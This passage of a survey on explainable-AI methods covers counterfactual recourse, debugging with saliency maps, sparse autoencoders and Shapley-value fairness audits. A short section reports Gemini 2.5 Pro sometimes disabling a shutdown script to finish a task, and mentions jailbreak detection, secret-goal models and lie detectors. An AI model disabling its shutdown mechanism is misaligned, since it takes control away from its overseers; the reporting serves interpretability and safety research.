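where the density, between 0 and 1, estimates how common such cases are. A step of length 1 through a region with density 0.1 costs 2.30. A step of length 2 through a region with density 0.5 costs only 1.39, so the method prefers the longer step. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route to a case that is itself common and that the model approves with enough confidence. Applicants can rule out steps they are unwilling to take, such as a divorce.

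The intermediate steps are meant to show how a person could make the suggested change. Telling a low-skilled applicant to double their salary is little help if they first need a qualification. But the data usually contain only one record per person, so a chain of similar records does not show that anyone has moved along it. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, describes the link between such a path and actionability as a hypothesis. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 by way of other zeros. They did not test whether people could follow the paths.

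NICE, the method by Brughmans and colleagues, looks at real people who got the desired decision and whose outcome the model predicted correctly. It finds the one most similar to the applicant, then copies that person's values into the applicant's record one at a time until the decision changes. Suppose this person earns 40,000 euros, has three years in the job and owes 10,000 euros, for a score of 8. Copying the income raises the applicant's score from 5 to 7, while copying the years in the job raises it only to 6. The version of NICE that aims to change few values therefore copies the income and stops.

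The resulting advice, to earn 40,000 euros, changes only one feature but by more than necessary, since 35,000 would be enough. Someone with that income and only two years in the job may also not resemble any real customer. Copying both values would reproduce a real customer exactly but require two changes. Brughmans and colleagues found this trade-off more generally when they compared ten versions of counterfactual algorithms on 40 datasets. Advice that resembled real cases more closely tended to require more or larger changes.

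One practical reason to accept some of that extra effort is that banks replace their models. Brughmans and colleagues cite research by Pawelczyk and colleagues suggesting that the shortest changes may stop working after a replacement. A counterfactual in a region with many real cases is more likely to keep working, because different models trained on the same data are more likely to agree there. NICE is also guaranteed to find a counterfactual, since in the worst case it can return the approved customer's whole record. But none of its four versions checks whether the applicant can make the changes, so some applicants may still have no recourse.

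### A game in which nearer examples worked better

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared near and realistic counterfactuals in an online game with 100 participants. Players fed a group of aliens leaves from five plants, and the group grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. Growth depended on plant 2, but only if plant 4 had a value of 1 or 2 or plant 5 had a value of at least 4. After every second round, players saw a diet that would have given a better result. For half of them this was the closest better diet, and for the other half it was the closest better diet in the model's training data.

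The researchers expected the second group to learn more, but players who saw the closest diets had more aliens in the last two of the 12 rounds. Averaged over the whole game, the difference was not significant. The two groups rated the explanations about equally, and players who saw the closest diets were no better at naming the plants that mattered.

The analysis covers only 74 participants. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 10 players from the first group and 16 from the second for rushing, failing attention checks or repeatedly giving the same answers. They had planned these exclusions in advance, but some depended on how people played, so the remaining groups may differ in more than the explanations they saw.

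A larger problem is that "realistic" had little meaning in this game. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the researchers trained the model on a sample of it so that the two kinds of explanation would differ. A diet missing from the sample was therefore no less realistic than one in it. Restricting the explanations to the sample made the suggested changes larger without making them more realistic in any way that could help a player. The experiment could show a drawback of manifold closeness but had little chance of showing a benefit.

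Learning a rule is also different from acting on advice. A small change helps a player see which plant made the difference, and a player who misunderstands can try again in the next round without penalty. The refused applicant does not have to understand the formula, but may need a year to carry out one suggestion. Kuhl and colleagues point out that players could make any change they liked and that changing one plant never affected another, which is rarely true of income, savings and age.

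### What else changes

When one feature affects another, the nearest counterfactual can overstate or understate the change a person needs to make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 is 25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs less than half of the 25,000 raise in the counterfactual.

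Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the cheapest intervention, meaning an action together with its effects on other features:

minimise cost(A; x), such that f(x after A) = approve

To calculate the result of an action, they need a causal model, which consists of a graph showing which features affect which and equations showing by how much. Suppose each further year in the job raises the loan applicant's income by 2,000 euros, or 0.2 in the formula's units. The calculation has three steps:

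1. Use the person's current values to find what the equation leaves unexplained. Two years in the job account for 0.4 of the applicant's income of 3, so the remaining 2.6 comes from other causes.
2. Apply the action. After waiting t more years, the applicant has 2 + t years in the job.
3. Work out the effects. Income becomes 2.6 + 0.2 × (2 + t) = 3 + 0.2t, and the score becomes 2 × (3 + 0.2t) + (2 + t) − 3 = 5 + 1.4t.

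The score reaches 6 when t is about 0.71, so the applicant has to wait less than nine months instead of a year. Side effects can also make a goal harder to reach. If the applicant gets a raise by changing employers, the years in the job fall to zero, and the new job has to pay 45,000 euros instead of 35,000.

An action can add to the normal causes of a feature or replace them. Someone who borrows money from family to increase their bank balance can keep saving from their salary, so the loan adds to the balance they would have had anyway. Karimi and colleagues distinguish this from an action that fixes a feature at a chosen value whatever else happens, such as putting crops in a heated greenhouse. The bank has to know which kind of action it is recommending before it can calculate the result.

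They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual generally produces the promised result only if those features do not affect any others. They also prove that the easiest intervention never takes more effort than an action based on the nearest counterfactual, provided both are possible and the causal model is right. For 50 people refused credit in a German dataset, actions based on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. One 32-year-old could wait a year and ask for about 800 dollars less, instead of waiting six years. But the researchers estimated the causal equations from the same kind of data and assumed they were correct when calculating the effort saved, and nobody followed the advice to test whether it worked.

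### When the causal model is wrong

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. In the bank's records, people who have been in a job longer may earn more because experience brings raises, or because people with well-paid jobs are less likely to leave. The data could look the same either way. If the second explanation is right, waiting does not increase anyone's income, and an applicant who comes back after 0.71 years has a score of 5.71 and is refused again.

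Ignoring causes means assuming that the features do not affect each other. Wachter and colleagues still leave causal models out because accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and because people can use a counterfactual for other purposes, such as finding a mistake in their records. If the bank has entered a debt of 10,000 euros that should be 5,000, correcting it does not affect the applicant's income. The argument for causal models is much stronger when someone has to change their life to follow the advice.

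*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and a method that needs only the causal graph to find actions that will probably work. For example, suppose the bank thinks a year in the job is equally likely to raise income by 0, 2,000 or 4,000 euros. The required wait is then 1, 0.71 or 0.56 years. Advice to wait 0.71 years would work in two of the three cases, and advice to wait a full year in all of them. A cautious bank could give the applicant both figures and explain the risk.

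Work published in 2026 has not removed the difficulty. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, combine strict rules written by experts with looser ones inferred from the data. The inferred rules save work, but they can be wrong for the same reason as any causal conclusion drawn from records alone. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies what happens when many people follow a model's advice. Doing so may change their ability to repay as well as their features, so that the bank needs a new model. The paper shows how to find stable advice under certain conditions, but it assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses that uncertainty.

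### Similar people, opposite advice

Robustness can conflict with recourse even when nothing about the model is uncertain. Suppose a bank approves small loans of up to 20,000 euros and secured loans of at least 40,000 euros, but nothing in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to 15,000 euros. Someone who asks for 29,000 should ask for 9,000 less, and someone who asks for 31,000 should ask for 9,000 more. If the advice changed smoothly between these two amounts, an applicant somewhere between them would be told to change nothing and would still be refused.

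Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this problem is general. They consider explanations that give one number per feature, which includes both feature attributions and the changes in a counterfactual. Such an explanation provides recourse if moving in the direction of its numbers can get the person a good enough result whenever one is within reach. It is robust if a tiny change in the input never makes it jump. Their theorem has these conditions:

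- The explanation points in only one direction.
- People can change their features by no more than a fixed distance, and there is room in the data for changes of at least that size.
- Whether a person is satisfied depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- Some change in the output would satisfy the person, but keeping the same output would not.

Under these conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no method can provide both recourse and robustness, though not every model has this conflict. For approval decisions without restrictions on which features people can change, both are possible if the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved inputs never leaves it. The nearest approved input by straight-line distance is then unique and changes continuously as the applicant's features change. The original loan formula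 has a convex approved region, but adding a single squared feature can make the region non-convex. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise with most of the more complex models used in practice.

A more basic problem is that feature attributions may not show the applicant what to change. Fokkema and colleagues tested several methods on a program that rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods each gave every pixel the same value. Darkening the background would have got the picture accepted, but none of the explanations showed this.

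They argue that recourse should take priority when the two properties conflict, and suggest offering several options instead of one. In the example with two loan sizes, both applicants could learn that they can ask for a smaller or a larger loan. Flipsets and the multiple counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues already offer several options, though for other reasons.

### The properties this goal needs

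For a refused applicant, the most important properties of an explanation are that the change it suggests leads to approval, that the applicant can make that change, and that the advice takes the change's side effects into account.

| Property | Importance for changing a decision | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | essential | The bank can check each suggestion by running the model. |
| Actionability | essential | It follows from the goal, but a correct action set requires knowledge of the person. |
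| Causality | essential when one change affects other features | The proofs are strong if the causal model is right, and it is rarely known. |
| Manifold closeness | useful against unreliable predictions and new models | The support comes from arguments and computer tests; the alien game did not test realistic advice fairly. |
| Sparsity | depends on the person | Studies of preferences give little reason to choose the fewest changes automatically. |
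| Robustness | secondary | It is sometimes impossible to combine with recourse, but offering several options can help. |
| Run time and model agnosticism | mainly matter to the bank | Speed makes it practical to explain every refusal; a method limited to linear models can prove that recourse does not exist. |

The studies of preferences and the alien game did not follow refused applicants to a second application, so the support for actionability and causality comes mainly from reasoning about what the goal requires. It is unknown how many more people would get loans if banks gave them better advice.

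## Explanations for finding a model's errors

A developer's goal of finding errors is easier to test than a loan applicant's goal, because researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how many people find it. The developer's goal is also common, since 18 of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had used explanations to debug a model. Hashemi and colleagues claim that people who debug or validate models don't need explanations to be short, but they support this only with the example of an imagined heart patient whose ten-feature explanation exposes a fault. The largest relevant experiments involved apartment prices and members of the public.

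### A visible formula and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four online experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

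The first experiment had five groups of about 250 people, including one without a model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed the model's good predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did.

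The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The formula adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. An invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms therefore got 700,000 dollars more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not. The later experiments changed the design to find out why:

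| Experiment | People | Design | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | harmful |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth | harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before they met the model | none detected |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about unusual apartments | harmful without the warning, none detected with it |

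Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this account, since people who had already studied the apartment, or who had seen the warning, corrected the model's mistake about equally well with and without the formula.

The model was easier to predict when it used few features, but the number of features had no strong effect on whether people noticed its mistakes. This supports the claim that finding errors does not require sparsity, though it does not show that longer explanations are better. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating typical prices, although this comparison was unplanned.

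The experiments also varied the model itself, while Hashemi and colleagues are concerned with how much to tell an expert about a model that may be very complicated. Participants only had to notice a bad prediction in passing, whereas a developer has time to look for its cause. The formula distracted participants, but it helped the researchers find a fault when they designed the test, a task closer to a developer's job. They saw that it gave bathrooms too much weight and invented an apartment that would expose the problem. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model.

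### Faults that researchers planted

Large neural networks have no formula that a developer could read in this way. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether developers could use saliency maps instead. They planted faults in image classifiers and compared maps from 15 methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.

To create one fault, the researchers pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy. The researchers then compared the maps from 15 explanation methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two scored below 0.08.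 All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, which took into account how each method explained the background alone. Most of the maps therefore revealed the fault.

Explanation maps were much less helpful for finding wrong labels. In one experiment, the labels of 10% of the training images were swapped, and each mislabeled image's map was compared with the one it would have had under the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99. A map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, and a dog can be the influential part whether the network has learned to label it a dog or a bird.

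The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw predictions and maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With two types of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds. With a third type, it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on maps in a subject they know less about.

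### Suspected and unsuspected faults

People in that study could see the strange backgrounds, but in practice a developer may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a misleading signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that the network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many the network reclassified as the chosen class. They called a network faulty if it reclassified more than 85% of these images, and sound if it reclassified fewer than 10% for each of the three signals.

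The table gives similarity scores for the hospital tag, using plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.73–0.77 |
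| Faulty and sound networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.39–0.42 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a suspicion about the tag, and the second shows that they also produce false alarms. With dog breeds, the maps for the network without the fault highlighted the tag about as strongly as those for the faulty network, so a developer could not tell from a highlighted tag which network was faulty.

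The third row concerns a developer who has never thought of the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. Their numbers support this less clearly, since they count scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, which means the maps did change. But a developer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand does not suggest a hospital tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some methods' ability to detect unknown signals. However, it also compares faulty networks with sound ones, so the practical difficulty remains.

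Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some learned in advance which misleading signals a model might rely on. Among those who did not learn this, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, so explanations made people more doubtful without leading them to reject the model. Among those who did, only people using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as "hospital tag". It therefore suits someone who already suspects a particular signal, although in the researchers' own tests it did poorly at detecting the blurred background even when they looked for it.

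An explanation can pass a faithfulness test without revealing an unsuspected fault. Suppose a programming error adds 100 points to the bank's score whenever an applicant's debt exceeds 200,000 euros. For the applicant who owes 10,000 euros, LIME's weights of 2, 1 and −3 still describe the formula perfectly, and any faithfulness test near that applicant will confirm it. The developer will find the error only by examining someone with a very large debt and then recognising the result as a mistake. Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, so they do not measure whether the developer has chosen the right cases or will understand the results.

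A suspected fault is easier to check, and the developer may not need an explanation method. They can test for it directly by adding the tag to some images and counting the changed predictions. Faithful explanations succeeded in XAIsim2real, where the fault was also suspected, since participants knew which feature the doctor was forbidden to use.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

Research on language models has made the same distinction important again. Of the machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations and 18% with feature attribution and saliency maps. Many researchers look for these concepts with sparse autoencoders, which supplied the features in Guo and colleagues' test with toxic comments.

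A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, h. In a common design, the autoencoder turns h into a longer list z and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = max(0, W × h + b)

ĥ = V × z + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep this sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ z

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list ĥ, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as "text in brackets". "Sparsity" here means that only a few of many thousands of latents are active at once, not that the list of input features is short. The explanation of a whole prompt can still be long, because each word may activate different latents.

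In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. These included requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The simple alternative was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in h with weights fitted to labelled examples.

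The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used one latent could not fit its training data. A detector that used about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the rebuilt list ĥ than on the original h, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

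The autoencoder did reveal that the harmful and harmless training examples had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a detector could have used as a shortcut. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, so the probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such shortcuts about as well with simpler methods. They also found that adding autoencoders to a set of standard detectors brought no consistent improvement.

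Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubts that we can learn much about autoencoders from the jailbreak test. Even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because a detector that uses few concepts does not necessarily work better on new data. Marks would prefer a test in which people read the latents and decide which ones a detector may use. Choosing latents this way could help a developer who knows about a shortcut but has no examples without it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders more directly, using artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

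### Judging explanations by proxy tasks

Smith and colleagues' team gave autoencoder research a lower priority after these results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later set out the team's general approach, which Nanda (2025) presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, on 1 December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuild h for a given level of sparsity, but had learned little about whether autoencoders were useful. It now recommends proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test, such as finding hidden aims in future models. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a secret goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it.

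The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like resistance to human control. The researchers found the cause without looking inside the network. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

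The team concludes that autoencoders are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that someone with a clear target does better to build a dataset for it. Searching the training data by meaning is an alternative for discovery, and Marks reports that it worked well in a secret-goal task of this kind.

A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they admit in their reasoning that they are about to lie. It would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without admitting it. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that it does not explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking the real goal.

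### The case for understanding first

Some researchers reject the demand that interpretability work be tied to a task. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It argues that when developers debug a model, several explanations of a fault may fit everything they can observe from outside, and knowing the mechanism would show which is right. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that task scores favour methods that beat a simple baseline, whether or not those methods improve anyone's understanding of the model.

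This argument is strongest for unsuspected faults, since nobody can design a task to test for a fault they have not imagined. Google DeepMind describes a discovery of this kind. Researchers studying why language models invent facts came across latents that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew about. They devised a test only after this discovery. By changing these latents, they could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar names, or say it did not know the answers to questions it normally answered correctly.

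The example supports exploring without a task, but also testing the result, because without a test the researchers would have had only a plausible label for some numbers. The Google DeepMind team accepts curiosity as a starting point but asks for a prediction that could turn out wrong, ideally after about two weeks. A deadline that short could end some slow but valuable projects. The team also describes successful work at Anthropic that began with a month or two of exploration and no clear goal.

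### What debugging and validation require

Hashemi and colleagues are probably right that developers don't need to insist on short explanations, since the shortest ones were the least useful in Guo and colleagues' test. But none of these studies compared long and short explanations of the same fault with professional developers, and the apartment experiments suggest that extra detail can make people miss an unusual case. A developer could start with a summary and open the details when something looks wrong.

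The studies of planted faults point to two needs missing from Hashemi and colleagues' list. One is a low rate of false alarms, which researchers can measure by running the same method on a sound model. The other is coverage: the explanations have to include the cases in which the fault appears. The familiar properties matter to different degrees, depending on whether the developer already has a suspicion:

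| Property | Checking a suspected fault | Looking for an unsuspected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | essential, unless a direct test of the model answers the question | essential, but no help if the developer examines the wrong cases |
| Sparsity | not required | not required; a summary may help people notice odd cases |
| Manifold closeness | can get in the way, as the apartment that exposed the bathroom error was invented | useful for finding faults that affect ordinary cases, but may hide rare ones |
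| Causality | secondary, since the developer can change the suspected feature alone | knowledge of real causes helps in recognising a shortcut |
| Actionability | not required | not required; the fault may involve a feature nobody can change |
| Run time | rarely important | important when the search covers many cases |
| Model agnosticism | convenient | convenient; developers can usually look inside their own models |

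## Explanations for detecting unfair treatment

A model can treat people unfairly without having the kind of fault a developer would look for. If a bank's past decisions were biased, a model that reproduces them exactly will pass every accuracy test against the bank's records. Someone has to look for the unfairness deliberately, and explanations are one way to do that.

Lists of explanation properties usually have a single entry for fairness, which covers two separate issues. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay et al., 2022) distinguishes between whether an explanation accurately shows how fair the model is and whether the explanation method works equally well for all groups. Explanations can be equally good for everyone whether or not the model is fair, and even a fair model can have explanations that are much less accurate for women than for men.

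### A feature the model never uses

Suppose a lender computes a risk score only from the district where an applicant lives. The district, x₁, is 1 for the riskier district and −1 for the other, and the score is f = x₁. The lender also records ethnicity, x₂, as 1 for applicants who belong to an ethnic minority and −1 for those who don't. Everyone in the riskier district belongs to the minority and nobody in the other district does, so x₂ always equals x₁. Half the applicants live in each district, so both features average 0.

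To explain the score of an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, SHAP needs the model's output when some features are missing. It can fill in the missing features with values from any applicant, which treats the features as independent, or only with values from applicants who share the known features.

| Known features | Output with gaps filled from any applicant | Output with gaps filled from matching applicants |
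|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| district | 1 | 1 |
| ethnic group | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

A feature's Shapley value here is the average of what it adds when nothing else is known and what it adds when the other feature is known. If gaps are filled from any applicant, the district gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the ethnic group gets (0 + 0)/2 = 0. If they are filled from matching applicants, each feature gets (1 + 0)/2 = ½.

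The values (1, 0) indicate whether the model uses a feature, and they correctly show that it ignores ethnic group. The values (½, ½) indicate whether a feature carries information that the model relies on, which ethnic group does because it reveals the district. Researchers call the independent version "interventional", "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the version that accounts for how features are related in the data "observational", "conditional" or "on-manifold". This section uses "independent" and "conditional".

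An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model uses ethnicity needs the independent values, because the conditional values would still be (½, ½) if the model used ethnicity and ignored the district. But an independent value of 0 for ethnicity would not show whether the district serves as a stand-in for it.

The size of a conditional value is also hard to interpret. If the lender recorded eight more features that always matched the district, each of the ten features would get a tenth of the attribution. Ethnic group would then look like a minor factor, although every decision would stay the same.

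### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) used a version of this example to argue for independent values. It treated a model's inputs as causes of its output. On this view, to find out what one input does, we should change it and leave the others alone, as in an experiment, even if the features always go together in real life. SHAP was originally defined with conditional values, and independent ones were used as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought SHAP should have been defined with independent values in the first place.

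In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values. Filling in missing features with values from any applicant produces people who could not exist, such as a minority resident of the district where no minority lives. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be meaningless. They tested this on artificial data with 20 related features, in which outliers had five features that contradicted the other fifteen. A correct explanation of why a case was an outlier should have ranked those five highest. With independent values, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Explanations using conditional values failed far less often.

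Their other experiment concerns hidden bias. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its independent Shapley value for sex was zero, but its conditional value was similar to the old network's. A company could use this trick to make a biased model look fair. However, the new network may have been less biased than the old one, since the 1.5% of people whose predictions changed could be those for whom sex had made the difference.

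Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. Independent values are true to the model, and conditional values are true to the data. They illustrate this with two experiments:

- For loan applicants, they trained a model to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. Following the independent ranking reduced the predicted risk much more.
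- For cancer research, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The model used few genes and tended to pick one from each group of related genes. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because the credit spread to related genes that the model had left out.

The loan result was almost guaranteed because the model, like the loan formula, was linear, so setting a feature to its average changed the output by exactly that feature's independent value. The gene result is more informative, but the researchers did about as well by combining independent values with a different kind of linear model, one that spreads weight across related genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours.

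In a third example, which is closer to an audit, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its independent value was zero. Its conditional value was not zero, because body mass index is related to waist size and the other inputs. If a lender had removed ethnicity from its model, an auditor could calculate ethnicity's conditional value in the same way to check whether the remaining inputs reveal it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with the removed feature, can also find inputs that reveal it.

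Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or independent values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) prefers conditional values and argues that giving unused features a value of zero matters little, because most trained models use every available feature to some degree. This argument is weak in fairness audits, where a company may have removed a protected feature on purpose. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for computing conditional values, warns that independent values can mislead when features are strongly related, and attributes their popularity to easier computation and convenient software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP tools compute independent values by default, so an auditor who accepts the default may not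 realize that this choice affects which question the audit answers.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, largely side with Chen and colleagues. They hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense until someone states them. They want researchers to report those assumptions with every result. The methods' names alone are not a reliable guide, since *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Frye and colleagues as supporters of the interventional approach, which Frye and colleagues oppose. The paper also tests for unequal treatment on US census data with both kinds of Shapley value, which is sensible when the auditor is unsure which question matters.

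*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, with values that depend on why the features are related. Suppose minority applicants live in the riskier district because landlords elsewhere turn them away. Ethnic group then influences the district, and the causal values are (½, ½). If a third factor determined both features, the causal values would be (1, 0). This distinction is relevant to fairness, but banks rarely have the causal knowledge needed to make it.

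### Looking for bias against a rare group

Hashemi and colleagues' example of job applicants with master's degrees raises a different problem with manifold closeness. These applicants are unusual but real, so a method that only rules out impossible records can still explain their results. The problem arises with methods that favour typical cases, such as FACE, which looks for a route through common records.

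Looking at typical cases can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants have a master's degree, the rest have a bachelor's, and the model takes 2 points off the score of anyone with a master's. If the degree is unrelated to the other features, its Shapley value is −2 × (1 − 0.05) = −1.9 for an applicant with a master's and +0.1 for everyone else. The average size of the effect over all applicants is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.19. A chart that ranks features by this average would place the degree near the bottom, although it lowers some applicants' scores by almost 2 points. An auditor who read the explanations of 20 random applicants would have a 36% chance of seeing nobody with a master's.

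The auditor should therefore select people from the rare group on purpose and rerun each record with the degree changed to a bachelor's. Some of the altered records may also be unusual, for example if the job normally requires a master's. Conditional values are little help here, because very few applicants with a master's will match on the other features.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

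Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured whether explanations describe a model equally well for different groups. They studied methods that imitate the model with a simpler one, such as LIME's linear function, and defined fidelity as the share of cases in which the two give the same answer. They then calculated the average difference in fidelity between groups, and how far the worst-served group fell below the overall average. These are their results for LIME explanations of neural networks, in percentage points:

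| Prediction and groups | Average fidelity difference between groups | Worst group's shortfall from the overall average | Difference in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 dollars, by sex | 20.6 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam, five racial groups | 12.2 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending, two racial groups | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

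Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case, so reporting only the average would have hidden the large differences in the first two rows. The group with the worst explanations is not always the smallest. In the income data, the worse-explained group must make up about two thirds of the people, because the difference is 20.6 points but the shortfall is only 6.9.

The last column matters to an auditor who uses the simpler model to judge whether the original is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the simpler model misstates the difference between two groups' average predictions by exactly the difference between its average errors for those groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one district and 40% from another, while the simpler model approves 55% and 45%. The simpler model's average errors are −5 and +5 points, so it shows a 10-point difference instead of the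 actual 20.

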